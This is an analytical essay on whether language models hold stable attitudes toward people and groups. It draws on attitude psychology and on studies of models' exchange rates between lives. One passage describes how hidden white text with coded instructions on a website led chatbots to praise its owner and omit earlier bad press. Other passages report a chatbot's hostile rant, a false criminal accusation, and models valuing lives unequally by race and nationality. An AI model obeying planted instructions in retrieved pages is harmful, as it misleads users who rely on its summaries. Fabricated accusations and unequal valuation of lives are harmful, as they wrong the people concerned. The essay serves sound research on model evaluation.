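# When a language model has a stable attitude toward a person or group

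## What an attitude is, and what makes one strong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often praise or disparage particular people, companies, nationalities and social groups. Such an evaluation may recur whenever the subject comes up, or it may result entirely from the wording of one question, instructions the user never sees, or chance. Psychologists have the same problem with people, who will give an opinion on almost anything when asked. Over about a century, psychologists have developed ways to tell a lasting attitude from a passing answer, and researchers now apply versions of those methods to models.

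The journalist Kevin Roose's experience with a Microsoft chatbot shows the difficulty. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from Understanding AI, recounts that in early 2023 Roose got early access to the chatbot Microsoft was adding to its Bing search engine, which went by the name Sydney, and talked with it for two hours. His article, which Willison dates to 16 February 2023 in *Notes from Bing Chat*, ran under a headline saying that the conversation had left him deeply unsettled. Within a few weeks Microsoft changed Bing so that users could no longer bring Sydney up.

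For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots turning hostile when his name came up. In the most striking example, reproduced by Longreads, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, which has no connection to Bing or Microsoft, how it felt about Kevin Roose "these days". It answered with a rant several paragraphs long that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose's theory was that later systems had trained on the coverage of his article, learned to associate his name with the end of a famous chatbot, and so saw him as "a threat".

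He then tried to improve his standing, as he described in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024). AI experts advised him to get flattering information onto websites that chatbots often use as sources. He added white text, invisible to human visitors, to his own site, along with coded instructions telling AI models to portray him favourably. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that within days chatbots were praising him and leaving out the earlier bad press unless someone asked for it. As a marker, Roose had also written in the hidden text that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated this but described it as humorous and untrue.

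If the chatbots had a settled dislike of Roose, a paragraph of white text seems unlikely to have removed it. The dislike may have remained, masked by the new text, or the chatbots may only ever have been repeating whatever pages they found. Roose said he could not rule out coincidence. The moon orphanages in ChatGPT's answer suggest that it drew on his website, but not that the website caused the praise. The screenshots also came from readers who had noticed something odd, so they probably underrepresent civil answers about him.

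### Defining an attitude

The most widely used definition comes from the social psychologists Eagly and Chaiken, who in 1993 described an attitude as a psychological tendency that people express by evaluating some entity with a degree of favour or disfavour. The entity, or target, can be a person, a group, a company, a policy or a product. Eagly and Chaiken distinguish this inner tendency from the responses that express it. A single remark is therefore evidence of an attitude but not proof of one, because it could have other causes. When researchers say that a language model has an attitude, they mean only that it tends to evaluate a target in one direction, which doesn't require any claim about feelings.

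Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, defines an attitude as an association in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it. It is a piece of knowledge like any other, and people link "cockroach" with "yuck" much as they link "bread" with "butter". These associations vary in strength. When one is strong, just mentioning the object brings the evaluation to mind, whether or not the person wants it to. At the other extreme, the person has no stored evaluation and makes one up on the spot when they have to answer, which is usually called a non-attitude.

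Fazio adds that the theory does not depend on any particular account of memory. An attitude can equally be a pattern of activity that a network produces because of its learned connection weights, and Fazio and colleagues built small simulated networks that acquire attitudes this way. A language model is a much larger network with learned connection weights, so this version of the definition applies to it almost unchanged.

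Psychologists disagree about whether attitudes are stored in memory. Norbert Schwarz and others argue that people compute each evaluation afresh from whatever is on their minds. In reply, Fazio cites experiments such as one by Hodges and Wilson, who asked people for an attitude, later had them explain their reasons, and then asked for the attitude again. The reasons people can easily put into words often represent their views poorly, and people who had answered slowly the first time shifted more toward the reasons they had just given than people who had answered quickly. If everyone were computing from scratch, both groups should have shifted equally. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, count both stored and momentary evaluations as attitudes. This is sensible, but it means that calling an evaluation an attitude does not indicate how long it will last.

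A belief is one of several things that are easy to mistake for an attitude. Albarracin and colleagues define a belief as a judgement about how likely it is that an object has some attribute. External evidence can settle at least some beliefs, such as the belief that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but most social attitudes vary from person to person and nothing can settle them. For example, The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, of the crimes he had covered for years. That accusation was a factual claim, so court records could show it was false, but no record could refute a dislike of Bernklau.

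Beliefs do feed attitudes, and an older theory, the expectancy-value model, gives the relation as a sum:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

A is the attitude, each b is the probability a person assigns to the object's having some attribute, and each e is how good or bad the person finds that attribute. Suppose two readers are both certain (b = 1) that Roose's article helped bring about Sydney's demise. One considers this a public service and gives it +2, while the other mourns Sydney and gives it −2. The same belief therefore adds 2 to one reader's attitude toward Roose and subtracts 2 from the other's. Roose's own explanation leaves out this evaluation. A model may well have learned to associate his name with the demise of a chatbot, but for "they saw me as a threat" to follow, something must also lead the model to evaluate that demise negatively.

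A mood, unlike an attitude, has no particular object. A chatbot instructed to play an embittered character would be rude about Roose and everyone else, so comparing its responses to other names would be enough to show that the rudeness isn't an attitude toward Roose. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are typically like. A model might call Roose a sensation-seeker because it describes reporters in general that way, without evaluating Roose in particular. A stereotype also need not match the evaluation of the group, since people can believe a group has a good quality and still dislike the group.

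### The four marks of a strong attitude

In 1995 the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined the strength of an attitude as the extent to which it shows "durability and impactfulness". Miller and Peterson (2004), in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, take this to mean that a strong attitude persists over time, resists change, affects how people process information, and guides what they do.

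The first two marks are easy to picture. To test resistance, Bassili asked people for their views on employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then presented counterarguments and asked whether these changed their minds. The effect on thinking is less obvious. In one experiment that Fazio describes, participants looked repeatedly at photographs of undergraduates and either rated each person's attractiveness or estimated their height. Later they saw the same photographs mixed with digitally altered versions and had to say which had changed. Those who had rated attractiveness were worse at noticing the changes, especially when the altered picture was close to the original. Their attitudes affected what they saw even though nobody was asking for their opinion at that stage.

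Researchers have had the most trouble linking attitudes to behaviour. In a 1934 study, Richard LaPiere compared what American hoteliers and restaurant owners said about serving a young Chinese couple with what they did when such a couple arrived. Their answers were far more negative than their behaviour. Tormala and Rucker (2025) explain in *Attitudes* that better measurement was part of the solution. Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes to being religious and also recorded 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals. The attitude predicted any single behaviour poorly but predicted the total across all 100 very well. A general attitude towards a target ought to show up as a tendency across many acts, so a single act is poor evidence of it.

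The marks depend on one another to some extent. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* points out that an attitude can hardly predict what people do next month unless it lasts until then. But Fazio warns against including behaviour in the definition of an attitude. If only attitudes that guide behaviour counted as attitudes, nobody could ask why some guide behaviour and others do not. Likewise, a model could have an attitude towards a group that never affects how it treats anyone, either because the attitude is weak or because something else suppresses it.

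An attitude can also be extreme without being strong. People strongly agree that they should brush their teeth every day, but William McGuire found in the 1960s that arguments easily weaken beliefs like this because people have never had to defend them. Similarly, "I hate Kevin Roose" expresses an extreme attitude, but it doesn't show whether the hatred would last through follow-up questions. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since Krosnick and Petty, reports that people whose weak attitudes are threatened sometimes act more extremely to recover their certainty.

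### Marks, predictors and the trouble with a single score

Much of the research on strength concerns features that tend to go with these four marks, rather than the marks themselves: how certain people are of their attitude, how important it is to them, how much they know about the target, and how accessible the attitude is, meaning how quickly it comes to mind. Tormala and Rucker argue that these features are predictors of strength and not strength itself, since an attitude may score high on one of them and still give way when first challenged.

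The distinction between predictors and marks of strength matters more for models, because the predictors are so much easier to collect. Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the link between certainty and durability was found in people, and researchers would have to establish it again for models before a confident tone could count as evidence of a lasting attitude. Miller and Peterson cite work by Holbrook and Krosnick in which even people's own reports of their knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility were virtually uncorrelated with indirect measures of the same features, such as response times. A model's report of its own certainty is itself generated text, and response time, the standard measure of accessibility, has no obvious counterpart in a system that does about the same amount of computation for each word.

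*Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) raises a deeper objection and questions whether strength is a single thing. Many researchers had averaged the predictors of strength into one index because they correlate. The paper argues that this is weak evidence for a single underlying quality, and shows why by analysing the same correlations, from data on attitudes to capital punishment and abortion, in two ways. Exploratory factor analysis, a common technique, groups importance and knowledge together as though both reflected one quality. A stricter technique tests that idea directly by measuring how badly it fits the data, on an index where 0.06 or less is acceptable. The idea of a single quality scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, while treating importance and knowledge as separate scored 0.03 and 0.06.

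The features of a strong attitude differ in their causes and effects. People who were certain of their view on a policy were less willing to accept any candidate but their own, but people who considered the policy important were not. Both groups said they intended to vote, but only importance predicted who did. Faced with conflicting evidence, people who knew a lot about an issue became more moderate, while people who cared a lot about it moved less towards moderation. Repeating an attitude makes it come to mind faster without making people more certain of it, while reading more about the target makes people more certain without making the attitude come to mind faster. Eaton and colleagues conclude that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several separable outcomes, which different causes produce in different ways.

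Some psychologists still defend the view that attitude strength is a single property, and the evidence against that view concerns the predictors of strength more directly than the four marks. But the objection to it is serious for anyone who wants to give a model a single "stability score". Suppose one model keeps its evaluation of a company through 95 per cent of rewordings but drops it in 95 per cent of arguments, while another keeps its evaluation half the time in both tests. Each averages 50 per cent. That average would mislead both a user who wants to know whether the chatbot will repeat its verdict tomorrow and a company that wants to know whether a customer can persuade it to change that verdict. It is better to report the marks separately and say which one each test measured.

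### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In training, the developer runs an enormous amount of internet text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes this procedure for a "base model". Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions. After the developer releases the model, the weights normally stay the same until a new version replaces them.

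Anything a model learned about Kevin Roose in training is in its weights. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes how the chatbot Sydney's writings spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers, including Roose's article, and then entered the training data of later models. This makes it plausible that Llama 3 had learned something about Roose and Sydney, but not that it had learned to dislike Roose.

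The model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. If one in fifty of a model's answers about Roose is hostile, and a thousand people ask about him, about twenty will get a hostile answer that they can screenshot and share. The operator can also adjust this sampling to make less probable words more or less likely to be picked. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* lists a poorly chosen sampling method among the likely causes of Sydney's behaviour, along with imperfect training and a long, strange system prompt.

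A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. Roose could not see the one Sydney was given. AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* compares him to the host of a party game who must guess the odd role each guest is playing. If the prompt had said that Sydney was a one-armed German astronaut, the same model would have written as one. A hostile answer may therefore belong to a persona, the character the model is speaking as, and a screenshot of the answer may not show the instructions that came before it.

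Many chatbots can also search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input before it answers. If Roose's hidden text had any effect, it almost certainly worked this way, because editing a website does not change the weights of a model already in service, and a few days is very little time to train and release another. The sudden praise is therefore poor evidence of what the models had learned in training, though it is good evidence of what text the chatbots retrieved that week.

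A new conversation usually starts from the same weights and the same system prompt. Nothing from earlier conversations carries over unless the product saves notes about the user and adds them to the model's input.

### What persistence means for a model

Psychologists say that an attitude persists when a person still holds it after weeks of ordinary life, including conversations and news. A model with fixed weights doesn't go through such weeks. With the same set-up, asking it on Monday and again on Friday is the same experiment as asking it twice on Monday in two windows, and any difference between the answers comes from random sampling. If Friday's answers differ consistently from Monday's, then the weights, the system prompt, or the pages that a search returns have changed. A new version released under an old name is more like a new respondent than like the same respondent a few days later.

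The inputs, however, can vary freely. Fazio remarks that what a network has learned constrains it to produce roughly the same pattern of activity for two similar inputs. So for a model, persistence has to mean that the same evaluation recurs across separate draws, fresh conversations, and rewordings and translations that preserve the question's meaning. Whether the evaluation also persists from one version to the next is a separate question, as much about the developer's training as about any one model.

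Let x be one way of asking about a target, and let each answer be scored from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable). The model's answers to x scatter around an average score, m(x). An attitude is persistent only if m(x) keeps its sign, and roughly its size, across many fair ways of asking. Asking one question a thousand times gives a precise value of m(x) only for that wording. The Llama 3 rant was a single answer to a single wording, and that wording was loaded, since "these days" suggests a history between the two parties.

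The other marks need less translation:

| Mark | Typical test in people | What stands in for it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Persists over time | Ask the same person again weeks later | Agreement across repeated draws, rewordings and languages, and separately across dates and versions |
| Resists change | Present counterarguments, then ask again | Change the framing, argue with the model, or have the user push for a different answer |
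| Shapes thinking | Look for effects on perception or memory when nobody has asked for an opinion | Look for an evaluation of the target in the network's internal activity, and alter that activity to see whether the output changes |
| Guides behaviour | Record votes, purchases or treatment of others | Compare how the model treats different people or groups in tasks where only the target differs |

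An attitude can persist without being resistant to argument much more easily in a model than in a person. Someone who loses an argument about Roose may think differently about him for months. A user might talk a chatbot out of its low opinion of Roose in five minutes, but the next user, in a new conversation, would find that opinion unchanged.

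## Answers given without an attitude behind them

Someone can talk a chatbot out of its low opinion of Kevin Roose only if it had that opinion to begin with. Chatbots, like most people, will usually answer a question even if they have no opinion on it. In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported that when interviewers around Cincinnati asked people whether they wanted the Public Affairs Act of 1975 repealed, about a third gave an opinion, although there was no such Act. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

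A similar doubt applies to the finding that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, values one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. The researchers got this figure by making GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two options. Critics doubt that it had any such preference before it had to choose.

### Converse's coin-tossers

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers at the University of Michigan had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, repeating many of the questions about policy. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. The same people were much more consistent about which party they supported.

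The timing of the changes suggests that people had not simply changed their minds. If opinions drift steadily, answers two years apart should resemble each other more than answers four years apart. For example, if the correlation over each two-year gap is 0.4 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the correlation over four years should be about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did.

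Converse proposed a model in which the public consisted of two groups. A minority had a firm opinion and never changed sides, while everyone else answered as though tossing a coin. He tested this with a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should have been useless for predicting their 1960 answers. The results matched this prediction almost exactly. Converse concluded that many people had no attitude on the matter and had picked a side because an interviewer expected an answer. Other questions fitted the model less well, and he did not claim that it described all of public opinion.

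### Mixed feelings and bad questions

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) explains the same instability differently. Most people have many conflicting thoughts about an issue. Someone asked about public spending may think of a relative's hospital bill in one interview and their own tax bill in the next. They answer from whichever thoughts come to mind first, which depends partly on the question's wording or that morning's news. Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people what was going through their heads as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and those whose considerations conflicted most gave the least stable answers when interviewed again.

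On this view, an unstable answer still carries information. Someone who favours more spending in seven interviews out of ten has more thoughts in favour of it than against it, or the thoughts in favour come to mind more easily. But the person has no single true answer that a better question would uncover.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blamed the questions instead. People may have a steady view that any one question captures badly, because it is vague or because they misread it. Errors of this kind tend to cancel out when researchers average many questions on the same subject. If each question has reliability r, meaning roughly the correlation between one such question and another, the average of k questions has reliability

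kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, the average of ten questions has a reliability of 0.87. When Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged answers to many questions on broad subjects such as the government's role in the economy, the averages were almost as stable over the years as party loyalty and predicted votes nearly as well.

That rules out the possibility that people answer at random across a whole subject, since an average of random answers would not predict anybody's vote. They could still answer particular questions at random. For example, a person can lean steadily towards free markets and still have no opinion about who should run the power stations.

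### What each explanation predicts about a model

Researchers have to vary the question to tell these explanations apart, because repeating one wording only measures that wording more precisely. Suppose a model tends to pick Japan over the United States. If it has no evaluation of the two countries, something irrelevant must be deciding its answers, such as a bias towards whichever option comes first, and the preference should disappear or reverse when such details change. If it has learned a mixture of considerations, its answers should shift in ways that make sense. For instance, mentioning poverty should make it choose poorer countries more often. If it has a steady view of the countries but individual questions measure that view badly, averaging its answers over each of two large, completely different sets of wordings should give the same ranking.

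A model may have an attitude behind some of its answers and not others. For example, it might have a stable view about Nigeria and the United States but none that distinguishes France from Italy.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are coherent enough to count as values. They described two states of the world, labelled A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled ten answers per order.

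From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because the choices vary from draw to draw, each utility is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the combined spread in the denominator gives 84 per cent. A computer adjusts every μ and σ until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible.

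They did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The largest models showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of comparisons not used in the fitting. For a simulated respondent that picked A or B at random, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

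GPT-4o's high overall score shows that it was not choosing at random on every pair. But most pairs from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids are easy, so the score is weak evidence about the hard ones. GPT-4o could have a stable overall ranking and still have no preference within many particular pairs. The averages reported by Ansolabehere and colleagues leave open a similar possibility.

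To compare people, Mazeika and colleagues added quantities. An outcome might be saving 10 people from Nigeria from a terminal illness, or saving 500. For each country they fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, a measures how much saving more lives adds to utility, and b is the utility of saving one person from that country. This is because ln 1 = 0. Because utility depends on the logarithm of N, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal.

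In GPT-4o's answers, one life from Japan was worth about ten from the United States. The full ranking, from highest to lowest, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a similar test on religion, one atheist's life was worth about ten Christians' lives.

"Utility Engineering" also compares the value placed on years of healthy life for named individuals. The education campaigner Malala Yousafzai came first, and Joe Biden and Paris Hilton came well below an unnamed middle-class American. Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin came last, in that order, below an anonymous AI agent. GPT-4o placed "you" above the middle-class American, which the paper describes as selfishness, but that description fits only if "you" means the model. When a critic tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini, healthy years were worth much more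 if they went to "you" than if they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The unqualified "you" may well have meant something closer to a human reader.

The individual results are also limited because Mazeika and colleagues dropped anyone whose utilities did not fit the curve closely. This is a reasonable precaution against meaningless ratios, but targets about whom the model has no settled evaluation are presumably more likely than most to fit badly. So we can't use the remaining exchange rates to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

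### How a small gap becomes a large ratio

"Ten American lives for one Japanese life" sounds like a ferocious preference. Whether it is one depends on a.

Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. To find how many American lives, M, equal one Japanese life, set the two utilities equal:

b(Japan) = a ln M + b(US), so M = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a) = exp(0.23 / a)

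M is about 1.3 when a = 1 and about 10 when a = 0.1. The gap between the countries is 0.23 in both cases, and only the weight the model gives to numbers has changed.

With a = 0.1, saving ten Americans instead of one adds only 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 to the utility. If we apply the choice formula with a spread of 1 for every outcome, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life in about 56 per cent of draws, and ten Americans over one American about as often. It seems odd to describe such a model as prizing the Japanese when its choices barely depend on how many people die.

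This example is constructed, and GPT-4o may not be like it. With smaller spreads, the same gap of 0.23 would produce very decisive choices. But the example shows why anyone reporting an exchange rate should also report its a and b and the raw percentages. A simple check is whether the model reliably prefers ten lives to one when everyone comes from the same country.

When the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose b is the same for both countries, but a is 0.5 for Japan and 0.4 for the United States. Then one Japanese life is worth one American life, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 316 American ones.

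### The neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries arose partly because the model had no way to decline. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, three times. In one version, it answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. In the other, they removed that option, so it had to favor one country.

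GPT-4o chose the middle point in every comparison when it was available, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it wasn't available, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues concluded that answers like these are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask for them, and that calling them deep-seated biases risks attributing to the model an effect of the test's design.

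As in the Cincinnati result, the opinions vanished when there was a way to avoid giving one. The demonstration is striking but narrower than it first appears, because it covered only one model and didn't measure exchange rates. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and never estimated how many lives from one country would balance a life from another. Using a four-point scale, they reproduced the broad finding that GPT-4o ranks countries when it has to, but they neither confirmed nor refuted the ten-to-one ratio.

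### The case for forcing a choice

Economists have used forced choices for decades. Defenders of the exchange rates argue that the format already allows for indifference, because a model with no preference between two options will pick each about half the time, and the fitted utilities will come out equal.

A model might always answer "A" when it is indifferent between two options. GPT-4o sometimes does this. Offered $3,000 or a car, it chose "A" whichever was listed first, which Mazeika and colleagues argue is how it expresses indifference. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they cut it to $1,000, so its preference varied sensibly with the amount and was balanced near $3,000. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern with "B".

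Asking each question in both orders cancels out a habit of picking "A". If a model picks "A" with probability p regardless of content, it picks Japan with probability p when Japan is listed first and 1 − p when Japan is listed second, which averages to one half. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the utilities much better at predicting new choices, as we would expect if the habit had masked indifference.

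This makes it hard to read the neutral answers as proof that GPT-4o had no preference. Khan and colleagues also ran every comparison in both directions. If GPT-4o didn't distinguish between the countries, it should have chosen each about equally often in the forced version too. It didn't, so something about the countries themselves must have influenced its choices.

Forced choices between equal options can't distinguish a tie-breaking habit from a strong preference. A shopper who has no preference between two brands of salt might take the one with the blue label every time. After a hundred trips, the choice formula would show an overwhelming preference for the blue brand, even though the shopper wouldn't pay a penny more for it.

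Exchange rates can, at least in principle, distinguish a preference from a tie-breaker, and this is the best argument for using them. If GPT-4o had used nationality only to break ties, it would have chosen the larger number of lives whenever the numbers differed, and the rate would have been close to 1. A rate of 10 means that nationality often outweighed the number of lives, at least in answers to that question.

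Defenders of the exchange rates also doubt the neutral answers. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking human lives, so "No preference" may be a learned response to any recognisable question on that topic. Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population if asked outright, and that the preference shows only in the overall pattern of its choices. Human surveys have a milder version of this problem, because some people with a slight preference choose the middle option, as do people with none.

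The problem with this argument is that it can explain away any neutral answer. A rule the model follows every time may also matter more in practice than a leaning that appears only when someone tells the model not to follow the rule.

### Which question was the model answering?

One critic reran the published code and suspected that GPT-4o had not understood the question as a choice between lives. The prompt described two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which the model preferred, without saying that choosing one group meant the other would die. A model might reasonably take this as a question about which of two pieces of news it would rather hear.

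News of the same rescue can mean different things in different places. The critic's example was malaria. News that doctors have saved someone in Nigeria from malaria is plainly good, but the same news from the United States is more worrying, because malaria is rare there and a case might mean an outbreak. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

The critic therefore spelled out the cost of each choice. One option now said that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other said the reverse. On the intended reading this adds no information. It changed GPT-4o's exchange rates considerably:

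| Lives GPT-4o treated as equal | Original wording | Cost of each choice spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |

The original wording gave 6.2 American lives in this rerun, not the published ten, so the size of the ratio is somewhat uncertain even when the wording stays the same. The direction was the same under both wordings in every row. The critic concluded that the order may be consistent but the magnitudes are not, and doubted that a single scale of value underlies all of GPT-4o's answers.

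Mantas Mazeika, first author on the exchange-rate paper, replied that the questions were indeed meant to compare states of the world against an assumed background. He said that mentioning terminal illness doesn't suggest an outbreak, since terminal illness occurs everywhere, and that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the utilities. He also thought the prompt made it fairly clear that the options were mutually exclusive. If it did, it is hard to see why saying so explicitly shrank the ratios so much. Mazeika agreed that the models do not have one utility function for all purposes.

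He added that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and suggested thinking of the two sets of results as fast, intuitive values and slow, deliberate ones. This is a weaker claim than the one some readers took from it, that the effect disappears in models that reason.

Zaller and Feldman's theory accounts for this quite well. A model that has to reply with one letter relies on whatever association is strongest at that moment, while a model that writes out its reasoning brings in others, including the principle that lives count equally. Writing out reasons affects other judgements too. When Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, asking for reasons first significantly changed the average rating on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested. The models were rating letters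 rather than nationalities, so this result doesn't show that reasoning changes how they value lives. It is also possible that reasoning just makes a trained rule more likely to determine the answer. Either way, the one-letter figures are a poor guide to the decisions of a system that will reason first.

### Race, sex and two names for the same people

A later replication applied a similar method to models released in 2025 and found results on race that were even more lopsided than GPT-4o's on nationality. In the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving white people from terminal illness was worth one-eighth as much as saving Black people and one-eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave white people one-twentieth as much weight as other racial groups, which it treated almost equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave much the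 same results as GPT-5.

Nearly every model also favoured women over men, though by a smaller margin. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two-thirds of a woman, and GPT-5 Mini had the largest reported gap, valuing one woman as much as 4.35 men. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across both race and sex. The replicator guessed that xAI had done this on purpose.

Random choice can't explain why several companies' models treat most groups alike and single out the same one, so the models must have learned something in common. Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that larger models' utilities are more alike, and they suggested overlapping training data as the reason. But the replication uses the same forced choice and ambiguous wording as the original study, so the size of its ratios is no more trustworthy.

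Its most revealing result is that Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" at nearly opposite ends of the categories it was offered, though the two phrases refer to largely the same people. "Undocumented immigrants" came first, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans. "Illegal aliens" came second from last, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

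If the exchange rates measured an attitude towards those people, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" should have ended up close together. Much of what the method picked up must instead come from the wording. "Undocumented immigrants" mostly appears in sympathetic writing and "illegal aliens" in hostile writing, and a model trained on both will have learned the difference in tone. The phrase may also reveal the asker's politics, and the model may be adjusting its answer to suit them. Similar effects could have influenced the results on race, since "white people" and "South Asians" may appear in writing that differs in tone.

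### Separating a hidden preference from one made by the format

The neutral-option test and the exchange rates each leave out something the other has. A better experiment would combine them, keeping "no preference" available while making the numbers unequal. Take a choice between saving one Japanese person and saving five Americans, and compare it with a forced choice between equal numbers:

| What lies behind the answers | One Japanese or five Americans, "no preference" allowed | Equal numbers, forced choice in both orders |
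|---|---|---|
| Lives count equally and nationality has no influence | Five Americans | Even split |
| Lives count equally and nationality breaks ties | Five Americans | Japan |
| A Japanese life counts for ten American ones | One Japanese | Japan |
| A trained rule against ranking lives | "No preference" | Depends on what the rule covers up |

The unequal choice is informative because anyone who thinks all lives are equal will save the five. A model that still answers "no preference" is declining to compare lives rather than valuing them equally. A model with a real ten-to-one preference should also show it when asked directly about intermediate ratios, choosing one Japanese life over two, five and eight American ones and switching at around ten. Researchers would then have observed the exchange rate instead of inferring it from a curve.

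If a trained rule stops the model from comparing the worth of lives, asking more questions about it is unlikely to reveal a preference. Researchers would need tasks that don't trigger the rule, such as dividing a budget between two clinics whose descriptions differ only in the country. An even split over many such tasks would leave little reason to suspect a hidden preference, while a split that consistently favours one country would show a preference that was missing from the neutral answers.

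Any ranking should also reappear in a format as different as possible from the forced choice. Researchers could have the model rate each country separately and see whether the order matches. They could also refer to each group by several names and use the variation between names to measure the effect of wording. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 figures, that variation would be larger than most of the differences between groups.

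As another control, modelled on Bishop's imaginary Act, researchers could invent two countries, give them plausible names, and run the whole procedure on them, from the forced choices to the fitted curves. A model cannot have learned an attitude towards the citizens of a place that doesn't exist. If the fitted curves make one citizen of the first invented country worth four of the second, then the same ratio between two real countries is no evidence of a preference either.

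## Telling a view of the target from a habit of answering

A chatbot that agrees with every statement will agree that Kevin Roose is trustworthy every time someone asks. It will also agree that he cannot be trusted, so its score is perfectly repeatable but carries no information about Roose.

Some models have a fixed habit of answering. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and five of them replied to every item with the same number, even when two items had opposite meanings. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give the same answer to a duplicated personality item about 73 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemma does so 99 per cent of the time. A fixed habit of answering would also produce Gemma's figure, so the figure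 alone doesn't show that Gemma is a more reliable respondent.

In psychology, a response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, one label or one position regardless of what the question is about. The best-known kind is acquiescence, a tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that its effect on people's survey answers is around 10 per cent.

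### Splitting an answer into parts

The usual remedy is to include reverse-keyed items, which are worded so that agreeing with them shows the opposite attitude from agreeing with the others. If most of the items praise X, "X cannot be trusted" is reverse-keyed. Approval of X should raise agreement with the praise and lower agreement with the criticism, whereas a habit of agreeing raises both.

Meyer and colleagues express this as a measurement model. On a scale with midpoint m, the answer x to an item is

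x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here θ is the trait the researcher wants to measure, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. In a test of attitudes, θ is the attitude towards the target.

Averaging over many items makes the noise small. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R is the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then

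F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the attitude:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

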